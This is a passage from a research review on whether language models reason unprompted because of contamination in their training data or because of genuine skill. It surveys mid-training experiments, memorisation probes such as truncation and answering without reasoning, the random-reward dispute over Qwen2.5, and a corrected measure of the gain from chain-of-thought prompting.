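Adding the short solutions had no effect beyond that of ordinary mathematical writing. This is weaker evidence against the contamination view than it first appears, because web pages about mathematics also contain many worked problems, and the short solutions came from loosely curated web documents. In later trials the researchers found that the source of the problems mattered a great deal, and they switched to collections closer to the benchmarks, some of them built from GSM8K and MATH.

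The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion tooks, 30% of which were problems with solutions. The first stage raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 30.5% to 56.0%. Accuracy rose further to 63.3% when the second stage used short solutions, but was almost unchanged at 56.1% when it used long ones. After reinforcement learning, however, the version trained on long solutions wrote the longest replies and was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-3B.

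So mid-training on reasoning can turn a model that responds badly to reinforcement learning into one that writes long solutions and benefits from doing so. But the researchers measured accuracy and reply length, and do not report how often Llama answered without showing its working. The prompt also affected reply length, which grew more smoothly when they replaced "Question:" and "Answer:" with a description of an assistant that reasons first. They leave it to future work to separate the effect of the question-and-answer layout from that of the content, which a test of Liu and colleagues' hypothesis would need.

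Other experiments with added reasoning data have focused on accuracy. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds machine-written reasoning to ordinary documents. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved almost no AIME 2024 problems after fine-tuning alone, but scored about 15 points higher when it was first mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of this data. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models first train on several of their own solutions to each GSM8K problem, which generally makes them more accurate after reinforcement learning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) varies the amount, complexity and diversity of reasoning data in both pretraining and fine-tuning to test whether early exposure has lasting benefits.

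*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controls the data at all three training stages. It counts a reply as fully correct only if both the steps and the answer are right, so a correct answer without steps would fail. This is a good test of whether a model's reasoning is sound, but it can't show whether the model would have reasoned without being asked.

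### Changing the word that starts a solution

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They studied Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose mid-training data included a great deal of worked mathematics. When prompted to give the final answer on its own line after "Answer:", the model got about 42% of MATH-500 right.

Accuracy depended heavily on the first few characters of the reply. The model usually began by adding a full stop to the end of the prompt. In 56% of replies it then started a new line, often with the word "Answer" or "Problem", and 25% of these replies were correct. In 29% it left a blank line, nearly always followed by "Okay", and 72% of these were correct. When the researchers supplied the full stop, the blank line and "Okay" themselves, accuracy rose to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained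 by reinforcement learning.

This counts against the strongest form of the contamination view. Unlike the 2023 base models that Wang and Zhou tested, Olmo-3-7B was deliberately trained on many worked solutions, yet a mathematics problem still wasn't enough to make it reason reliably. However, the word "Answer:" in the prompt may have made short replies more likely.

Reinforcement learning mostly changed how replies began. In the researchers' own training run, it raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65%. They then had one model continue openings written by the other. The base model got 77.7% right when continuing the reinforcement-trained model's openings, while the reinforcement-trained model got 43.7% right when continuing the base model's. In this case, post-training made the model much more likely to start reasoning but did little to improve how well it continued. The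 researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and they caution that longer post-training may add more.

"Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data. To test whether this was why the word worked, Wang, Dravid and colleagues went back to the end of pretraining and repeated a tenth of the mid-training, 10 billion tokens, with edited text. In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 for each word the researchers supplied after the blank line.

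| Opening word supplied | Original text | "Okay" became "chicken" | "Question:" also became "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

With the original text, "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it solved the problem in the prompt. After the second edit, "Okay" led it to write a new question instead of a solution. A run on the full 100 billion tokens confirmed the first result. With "Chicken", the edited model reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model.

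This is causal evidence for the mechanism behind the contamination view. If certain text regularly comes before reasoning in training, the same text can trigger reasoning later, even when its meaning is unrelated to the task. But the researchers changed the opening word of the reply, whereas under the contamination view the problem itself triggers the reasoning.

Some results fit the skill view better. "Okay" still worked after its removal from the mid-training data, and it had already improved accuracy before mid-training began. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 148,600 traces but worked almost as well as "Okay" with the original text, at 30.4%. People also write "okay" and "hmm" when they think something through, so the model may have learned from ordinary text what usually follows them.

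The opening word also affected how the model worked through a problem. After "Okay", 97% of replies contained phrases about checking the work. After "To", only 5% did, and the replies read more like a textbook. "Answer" led to short answers. The model's internal activations showed a matching pattern when compared with those for its training documents. "Okay" moved them towards reasoning traces, "To" towards mathematical exposition and "Answer" towards short questions and answers.

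The researchers also raised the share of reasoning traces in the last stage of pretraining for a second model, SmolLM3-3B, from 0.55% to 10%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 5.4% to 9.5% with no opening word supplied, and it rose from 19.3% to 25.1% with "Okay". On GSM8K, the model with more traces got 6.1% right with no opening word and 53.8% with "Okay", so it could solve over half of these problems but still rarely did so by default.

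The layout of the traces may explain this. In SmolLM3's data, "Okay" usually comes straight after a marker that opens a block of thinking. With the original wording and 10% traces, the model gave "Okay" a probability of 89% after that marker but only 0.3% after a blank line. It seems to have learned to reason when it sees the marker more than when it sees a mathematics problem. The default also depended heavily on the prompt. With a different prompt that asked for a boxed answer, the same model got 21.1% of MATH-500 right with no opening word and 24.4% with "Okay".

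In another edit, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout Olmo-3-7B's mid-training text. Before the edit, the model got 12.2% of MATH-500 right when the prompt said "Think step by step" and 6.4% when it said "Think duck duck goose". After the edit, it got 14.9% and 16.5%, respectively. So the effect of an instruction to reason depends partly on what text it appeared next to in training. The same may be true of an instruction not to reason, though the researchers didn't test one. If so, the training data would affect both how likely the model is to write a worked solution by default and how much the instruction changes that likelihood.

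These experiments mostly measured accuracy and inferred reasoning from it, though the researchers also looked at the replies. Small differences in default accuracy, meaning accuracy with no opening word, are hard to interpret. Replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the training data removed no solutions, but it raised Olmo-3-7B's default accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10 points with one prompt and lowered it by about 6 with another.

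### Taking the solutions out

These studies added worked solutions to a model's training data, exchanged one kind for another, or changed the words around them. None removed worked solutions and then measured how often the model reasoned when told to give only the answer.

The same methods would make such an experiment feasible. Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data are public, and 10 billion tokens were enough for the word edits to have a clear effect. Researchers could train one version on the original data and another on data with every worked solution cut to its final answer and unrelated text added to keep the length the same. Both versions would need the same post-training, without any mathematics, so that they could follow instructions. The researchers could then forbid reasoning and count the replies that contained it anyway, as Lei and colleagues did.

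The version without solutions would probably be worse at mathematics, so it might stop writing steps because it can no longer carry them out. Using problems that both versions can solve without writing out steps would reduce this risk. A large drop in written steps on those problems would then be good evidence for the contamination view. No drop would be harder to interpret, because the web pages used to pretrain both versions would already have contained many worked solutions.

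## Whether the written steps are recalled or worked out

Removing worked solutions from the training data would help show where models learn to write out steps, but not how they produce those steps. A model might reproduce a solution from its training data, apply a method learned from many similar problems, or reason in a way that also works on unfamiliar tasks. All three can lead to the same correct answer, so researchers change the problem and check whether the model still gets it right.

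### What each test can tell apart

The table gives the expected result for a model that relies on only one of these, assuming it can do the arithmetic the steps require.

| Test | Recalled solution | Practised method | Reasoning that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a question from its first half | Often succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Same question in new words | Succeeds only if the memory doesn't depend on the wording | Succeeds | Succeeds |
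| Same question with new numbers | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| New question of the same kind | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Different kind of task | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Researchers can distinguish general reasoning from a method the model learned in training for one kind of task only by testing it on a different kind. To choose that test, they need to know which kinds of task the model was trained on. They rarely know this, so in most studies they change the wording or numbers in existing questions, or write new questions of the same kind.

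### Small models trained on copies of MATH

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of recall in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including its solutions. The total amount of training text was fixed for each model size, so more copies meant fewer web pages. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 3,162 copies made up nearly two-thirds.

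Models that had trained on ten copies or fewer did about as badly on the test as those that had trained on none. Accuracy jumped at around 100 copies, and some of the most contaminated models got nearly every problem right.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made two new versions of the test problems, one with only the wording changed and one with only the numbers changed. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04% on both, whatever the size of the model or the number of copies. These models could write a complete, correct solution to a competition problem but couldn't solve the same problem with a different number in it. So a correct written solution is not, by itself, evidence that a model worked anything out. The failure on reworded problems also shows that the models' memorised solutions depended on the exact text of the problems.

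A single copy had an effect well before it changed the scores. The researchers measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. For each number of copies, R, they fitted a curve to show how loss falls as the computation used in pretraining, C, increases:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

E is the level the loss would approach with unlimited computation. It was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve holds for much larger models, no amount of computation spent on clean text would match the effect of one copy. Yet the models trained on one copy still couldn't write out the solutions, so a model's loss on a text can drop substantially without the model being able to reproduce it.

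To recite a solution, a model has to keep choosing the memorised token. If it has a 99% chance of doing so at each step, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only about 2% of the time. Its chances also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program running the model picks each token. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

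Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. At a temperature of 1, accuracy was up to 40 times lower for heavily contaminated models, and models with 1,000 copies fell to the level of clean ones. Accuracy dropped more on longer solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

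The researchers explain this with a formula for a model's chance of reciting a whole solution. They found that a model's loss usually falls as it gets further into a solution, roughly as E + A × t^(−α) at token t. (E and α now describe one model's loss along a solution.) Adding this up over T tokens gives:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − (A ÷ (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

This leads to three possibilities:

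- If E is above zero, the chance of reciting a solution shrinks exponentially with its length, so the model almost never completes a long one.
- If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero.
- If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the model becomes more certain fast enough for the chance to level off above zero, so it can recite even very long solutions.

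Raising the temperature to T reduces α to roughly α/T, which can move a model from the third case to the second. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity to detect contamination without seeing the training data. The sensitivity would only be a clue, because models that work out their steps also make more mistakes at high temperatures. However, these models can often word a step differently and still be right.

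These results are hard to apply to large models, mainly because the clean models also scored about 0% on MATH. Even if the copies had taught a model how people usually solve competition problems, it would have been too weak to carry out the method with new numbers, so the accuracy scores couldn't have shown that it had learned the method. Large models can do the calculations, and those in the short-path study solved about 95% of GSM8K problems with changed numbers and stories.

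The losses gave slight evidence of a practised method. When the researchers fine-tuned contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems, loss on the renumbered test problems fell in 14 of 17 cases. Loss on the original test problems rose for models that had trained on more than ten copies of them. The models seem to have learned something general about the task while forgetting some of the solutions they had memorised.

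### Planted questions and later training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started with Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, which already had some mathematical ability. They trained two versions of each model on another 25 billion tokens. For one version, they added five copies of the GSM8K test questions to the first 2 billion tokens.

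Both versions also trained on about 6.5 billion tokens of OpenMath-Instruct, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The "clean" models therefore still had task contamination, even though they had not trained on the planted questions. The comparison isolates the effect of training on the test questions in models that had all trained on the task.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K rose sharply when it reached the planted questions, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens it had fallen back to about the same level as the clean version. The contaminated model regained its lead after post-training, even though post-training used only GSM8K's separate training problems. It finished more than 2 points ahead in nearly every case, and about 4 points ahead at most. Someone who tested the models only at the end of pretraining would have concluded that the planted questions no longer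 mattered.

GSMPlus is a benchmark of altered GSM8K questions. After fine-tuning on written solutions, the contaminated models had a larger lead on GSM8K but almost none on GSMPlus, as expected if they were recalling solutions. When they were trained with reinforcement learning instead, they also had a small lead on GSMPlus. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into a more general skill. This is plausible, but the models had seen the original questions, so the improvement may not extend to unrelated problems. The leads are also small, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

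Every test question came with "Let's think step by step", so the study doesn't show whether the planted solutions made the models more likely to write steps without being asked.

### New questions of the same kind

An older approach is to write a new benchmark that matches the old one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. They checked the match in several ways. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved slightly more GSM1k problems on average (4.36) than GSM8K problems (4.07).

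Models in the Phi and Mistral families consistently did worse on the new problems, and the largest drop for any model was 8%. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised the test.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still got more than half of GSM1k right, so it can't have relied entirely on stored solutions.

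Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the models that showed no drop. The developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have taken that care only with its largest model.

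GSM1k can't detect practice on the task, because practice on problems like those in GSM8K should raise scores on both benchmarks equally. OLMo 2, for example, trained on billions of tokens of such problems. The prompts also included five worked examples, which gave the models a strong cue to write out steps.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that are worded differently from a test question but so similar that a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. For example, one test question is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program for the same job.

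A search of 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data found duplicates of every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The best of the standard filters, which look for shared strings of text, removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

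To find out whether such duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of deduction from short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but accuracy on TrueDetective, another benchmark of mystery stories, hardly changed. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at new questions from the same benchmark but not at related benchmarks. A model that has practised a method should show this pattern.

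The evidence that the improvement stops there is weaker. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so the benchmark may be too hard to reveal a modest improvement. In the programming experiment, fine-tuning on rewritten MBPP questions raised accuracy by 7 points on unseen MBPP questions and by almost 12 on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fine-tuning on rewritten questions barely helped even with the puzzles they came from.

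The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of contamination. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, so roughly 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated any given question. When they mixed rewritten MuSR questions into ordinary fine-tuning data at this rate, all three models they tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than with clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because accuracy fell during training on clean data. The rate is also realistic only for MBPP, since the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

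None of these benchmarks is mathematical, though the same thing probably happens in mathematics. Olmo 3's developers modelled problems on MATH, which is a much more deliberate form of practice than training on accidental duplicates.

### Two readings of Qwen2.5

Reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 but did little for Llama's. This odd result has led to a dispute over whether Qwen2.5 relies on recall.

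Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 was trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the continuation matched the rest exactly. The table shows the percentage of problems for which it did.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
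| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When given only part of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of them. A model can't work out the missing part of a question, and a few lucky guesses wouldn't produce that rate. The model also failed to complete the problems published after its release, so it must have trained on many of the MATH-500 questions.

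It is less clear that the model had memorised their solutions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks for how many n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then wrote out a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. No one had asked for either, so this looks like training text in which the solution followed the question. But once the model had written the full question, it could have worked out the solution afresh. Either explanation would also fit the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems, close to the share of questions it completed exactly.

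To test their explanation of why random rewards had helped, the researchers built a generator that combines random numbers and operators into new arithmetic expressions of any length. The two examples in the paper take 5 and 10 steps. Qwen2.5 can't have memorised the generated expressions, and its accuracy fell steadily as they got longer. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. The researchers conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve what it had memorised.

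Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, disagree. They accept that Qwen2.5 may have seen the mathematics benchmarks, but argue that random rewards help whenever a model is already good at a task. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k of the n − c wrong attempts ÷ number of ways to choose k of all n attempts)

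Their main evidence is a set of problems called Operation, from a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama completed any truncated Operation problem exactly, but both had high pass@k scores. Training with random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On most of the tasks the models were bad at, random rewards had no effect or lowered accuracy.

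So random rewards can work without memorised test questions. This weakens the inference in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, because random arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in difficulty and type as well as in being new. But part of the improvement in the Operation result may have come from presenting answers properly, since rewarding Qwen only for using the right format raised its accuracy to 37.2%.

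The two papers disagree more about the effect of the rewards than about what the model saw in training. Qwen2.5's completions of truncated questions are strong evidence that it had seen much of MATH-500, and *Mirage or Method?* reports similar completion rates. A high pass@k score doesn't show where an ability came from. Extensive training on similar problems would produce a high score, and the truncation test can't detect that training. A good fit between model and task is therefore an alternative explanation to test-set contamination, but not to task contamination, which may have created the fit.

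### Cutting the reasoning off

A model's written steps may make it harder to notice that it has memorised an answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed the Zero-CoT Probe to detect memorised answers. The probe starts the model's reply with "The final answer is" and an open box, so the model must answer at once, and then compares the model's accuracy on original and altered problems.

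The altered problems have new stories and numbers but need the same steps. In one original, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the question is how many pages each book has on average (the answer is 160). In the altered version, a stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch (the answer is 270). A model that can do such calculations without writing them down should perform equally well on both. People who compared 200 pairs judged the difficulty equal in 187 of them.

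The table shows accuracy in percent when the models had to answer immediately. The first five rows use problems from training sets, which the developers say they trained on. GSM1k is newer than the two models tested on it.

| Model | Problems | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K, training set | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, training set | 37.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH, training set | 49.3 | 31.3 |
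| OLMo 2 | MATH, training set | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 3 | MATH, training set | 22.1 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | 16.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k | 23.3 | 22.2 |

Models did better on problems they had trained on, but had no such advantage on GSM1k. Much of the advantage remained when only the wording of the problems changed. For example, Qwen2.5-Math solved 43.1% of the reworded MATH problems. These models' memorisation depended less on the exact text than that of the small models Schaeffer and colleagues trained.

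The researchers turn the statistical significance of each gap into a score they call Contamination Confidence. From a p-value, p, below about 0.37, they calculate:

B = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p), and confidence = B ÷ (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination. The confidence score is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming contamination was as likely as not beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 0.71, and a score of 0.5 means no evidence. The score depends on the number of problems tested, so it isn't a direct measure of how much a model has memorised.

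Lan and colleagues also deliberately contaminated two models by fine-tuning them on reworded problems with full reasoning and answers, then applying reinforcement learning. The probe detected contamination on the problems used in training and found little or no evidence of it on held-out problems. Although the training data always put reasoning between question and answer, the models still became better at answering without reasoning first. Training on worked solutions can therefore teach a model both to write steps and to answer without them.

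When the models could write out their reasoning, they did about equally well on original and altered problems. This is the basis for the claim that reasoning hides memorisation, and a good reason not to treat equal scores as proof of clean training data. But the same result suggests that the written steps helped the models reach their answers. They had memorised some answers to the original problems but had none stored for the altered ones, and writing out the steps was enough to make up the difference.

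The probe is harder to use on commercial models that don't let an evaluator start the reply. Lan and colleagues instead told these models to put only the final answer in the box, and reported that this worked consistently. Lei and colleagues found that some models kept reasoning despite a similar instruction, so an evaluator would need to check the replies for reasoning.

### What transfer reveals about the habit

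Failure on altered problems is good evidence of recall if the model can normally solve problems of that difficulty. Success shows that the model isn't only reciting, but it may still have been trained on the task. The contamination explanation of spontaneous reasoning predicts such success, because a model trained on thousands of worked solutions should have learned to write new ones.

Changing a problem's numbers is also becoming a weaker test as developers generate more training problems. A researcher who alters a MATH problem to test Olmo 3 may produce a problem very similar to one of the 100 variants that its developers wrote for each training problem. The model could then succeed because it was trained on similar problems, or even by recalling a variant.

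The habit of writing out steps can also spread to more tasks, or fewer, than the ability to get them right. A model might write confident steps on an unfamiliar task and get them wrong, as PaLM-2 did when it lost track of a series of coin flips. It might also have a method that works on an unfamiliar task but not use it unless asked, as ChatGPT did when joining the last letters of words. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to record accuracy on new problems, whether the model wrote out its steps, and whether anything in the prompt asked it to.

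## How spontaneous reasoning distorts the measured gain from step-by-step prompting

A model that writes out its steps unasked, for whatever reason, already gets some of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting in the direct-answer condition, so the measured gain is too small. Some models reason unasked on nearly every question and others almost never, so the error can also change which model seems to benefit most.

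In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues measured this error by comparing the same models against two direct-answer baselines. They did not examine what any model had trained on, so their results show how large the error is, but not whether task contamination causes it.

### Two ways to get a direct answer

The main panel had 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers repeated the experiment on six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship. They turned off the thinking mode of every model that had one. Each model then answered every question in three conditions:

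- Chain of thought: the prompt asked for a final answer in a box and added "Let's think step by step."
- Requested baseline: the prompt asked for the final answer alone, and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens.
- Forced baseline: the prompt was the same, but the researchers opened the answer box in the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The questions came from GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult logic and language tasks. The researchers held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to test their findings after all the other analyses were finished. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Some of the answers are long names, so the forced baseline allowed 64 tokens on this benchmark.

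Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change a model's accuracy, so the researchers drew 24 prompt templates at random for each benchmark and averaged each model's gain over them.

They also scored the answers in two ways. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the required format, while content scoring also accepts correct answers in a different format. Three of the researchers checked 215 answers that only content scoring had accepted, and 98.1% were correct. The figures below use strict scoring unless noted otherwise.

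### How often the models gave long answers

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. A model's long-answer share, w, is the proportion of its requested answers that are long. Across models, w averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100%.

Anyone can calculate w from the lengths of the replies, without knowing the right answers. But w overstates how often models reason, because many long replies contain no reasoning. They may only restate the question or comment on the format. Claude Opus 5 judged whether 2,525 sampled replies contained reasoning, without seeing which model wrote them. Multiplying w by the share of long replies in which Opus found reasoning suggests that models reasoned in about 27% of requested answers on GSM8K, 29% on MATH-500 and 14% on BIG-Bench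 Hard.

These shares depend on a difficult judgement. Two people labelled 150 of the same replies. One agreed with Opus on 84% of them and the other on 85%, and they agreed with each other on 82%. Most disagreements were about whether extra text counted as a reasoning step.

Qwen4-Max reasoned far more than the average model. It gave long answers to 76% of the questions on each mathematics benchmark, and all 80 of these answers in the judge's sample contained a reasoning step. It was also the most accurate of the 36 models on both benchmarks in all three conditions, so spontaneous reasoning is not limited to small or outdated models. Among the larger models, size predicted spontaneous reasoning poorly. On GSM8K, w was 41% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 27% for its 8-billion-parameter relative, but under 1% for the 675-billion-parameter Mistral model.

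Models were more likely to give long answers to harder questions. The researchers defined a question's difficulty for one model as the percentage of the other models that got it wrong in the forced baseline. On both mathematics benchmarks, each 10-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. At that rate, a question 50 points harder would raise a model's chance of giving a long answer from 43% to about 56%.

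This fits the skill view, though the effects of difficulty and training data are hard to separate here too, and the effect is small compared with the differences between models.

### Deriving the correction

Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline and R its accuracy in the requested baseline. R is an average over long and short replies:

R = (1 − w) × accuracy of short replies + w × accuracy of long replies

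Two assumptions make it possible to estimate R from the other numbers. One is that short requested answers are as accurate as forced ones, F. The other is that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, C. Then:

R = (1 − w)F + wC

C − R = C − (1 − w)F − wC = (1 − w)(C − F)

So the gain over the requested baseline should be about (1 − w) times the gain over the forced baseline. Ariel and colleagues call this product the corrected gain. The table shows the calculation for two invented models.

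| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with chain of thought, C | 90 | 80 |
| Accuracy in the forced baseline, F | 30 | 40 |
| Long-answer share, w | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gain over the forced baseline, C − F | 60 | 40 |
| Expected accuracy in the requested baseline, R | 78 | 40 |
| Expected gain over the requested baseline, C − R | 12 | 40 |

Writing out steps helps model A more than model B, as a comparison with the forced baseline shows. But A already writes out steps in four-fifths of its answers under the requested baseline, so asking it to reason adds only 12 points. A researcher who used that baseline would report that B benefits more than three times as much as A.

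Both assumptions are only roughly true. On MATH-500, 38.0% of long requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. Long requested answers therefore gained most, but not all, of the benefit of chain of thought. Short requested answers were correct 24.3% of the time, compared with 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

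If long replies close only a share k of the gap between F and C, the expected gain over the requested baseline is (1 − kw)(C − F). For model A with k = 0.5, the gain would be 36 points rather than 12, much closer to B's 40 but still below it. For the median model on MATH-500, k was 0.47. The corrected gain can therefore put models in roughly the right order while understating some individual gains.

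The formula also does not account for models' tendency to write longer answers to harder questions. The researchers tried a version based only on the questions each model answered briefly. Using it to choose models gave slightly better results on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard and slightly worse results on MATH-500.

The correction worked well for Qwen4-Max. In a run on all 398 MATH-500 questions with eight templates, its gain from chain of thought was 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced baseline. The margins of error on these gains, 1.5 to 3.9 and 12.5 to 19.5, do not overlap. The model gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the corrected gain was 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 measured over the requested baseline.

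The next table gives Qwen4-Max's results on smaller samples of 100 questions per benchmark. Accuracy and w are in percent, and gains are in points.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chain of thought | 96.3 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Accuracy, requested baseline | 94.9 | 95.5 | 84.0 |
| Accuracy, forced baseline | 90.2 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Long-answer share, w | 76 | 76 | 39 |
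| Gain over the requested baseline | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Gain over the forced baseline | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Corrected gain | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

Qwen4-Max got 84% of these competition problems right in the forced baseline, with room for only a few words. It may be able to do a lot of calculation internally, but it may also have memorised some of the answers. An earlier Qwen model had evidently seen many MATH-500 questions in training. Forcing the answer deals with spontaneous reasoning but not with test-set contamination, because memorised answers would raise F and shrink the gain even in a perfect forced baseline.

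### Which models seem to gain most

For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which model gained more from chain of thought under each baseline. Changing the baseline reversed the order for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard.

Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but many were not. Counting only the MATH-500 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart whichever baseline the researchers used leaves 314, of which 50 still changed order. Changing only the prompt template reversed far fewer pairs, between 4% and 8%. The one-in-five figure depends on which models are in the panel. Under content scoring, resampling the models gave a plausible range of 12% to 33% on GSM8K.

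Long answers caused most of the reversals in mathematics. When the researchers recalculated the difference between the baselines using only the long requested answers, they reproduced 58 of the 83 reversals on GSM8K and 66 of the 84 on MATH-500. Using only the short answers, they reproduced 12 on GSM8K and 13 on MATH-500.

If w explains the reversals, multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w should restore the order found with the requested baseline. On MATH-500, this reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406. On GSM8K, it reduced the number only from 83 to 48. The 16-token cutoff seems to have been too low there, because a cutoff of 32 tokens left 21 pairs in the wrong order. A model that gives a number in a full sentence can go past 16 tokens without calculating anything.

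On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only with content scoring, where it reduced the number of misordered pairs from 85 to 47. Strict scoring rejected many short requested answers because they had no box, a formatting problem that w can't correct.

The six larger models gave similar results with content scoring. Changing the baseline reversed the order of the gains in 9 of their 45 pairs across the three benchmarks, although several of those 9 pairs had nearly equal gains. The experiment included only one model of each size, so it can't show whether the distortion grows or shrinks as models get bigger.

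### Changing one sentence of the prompt

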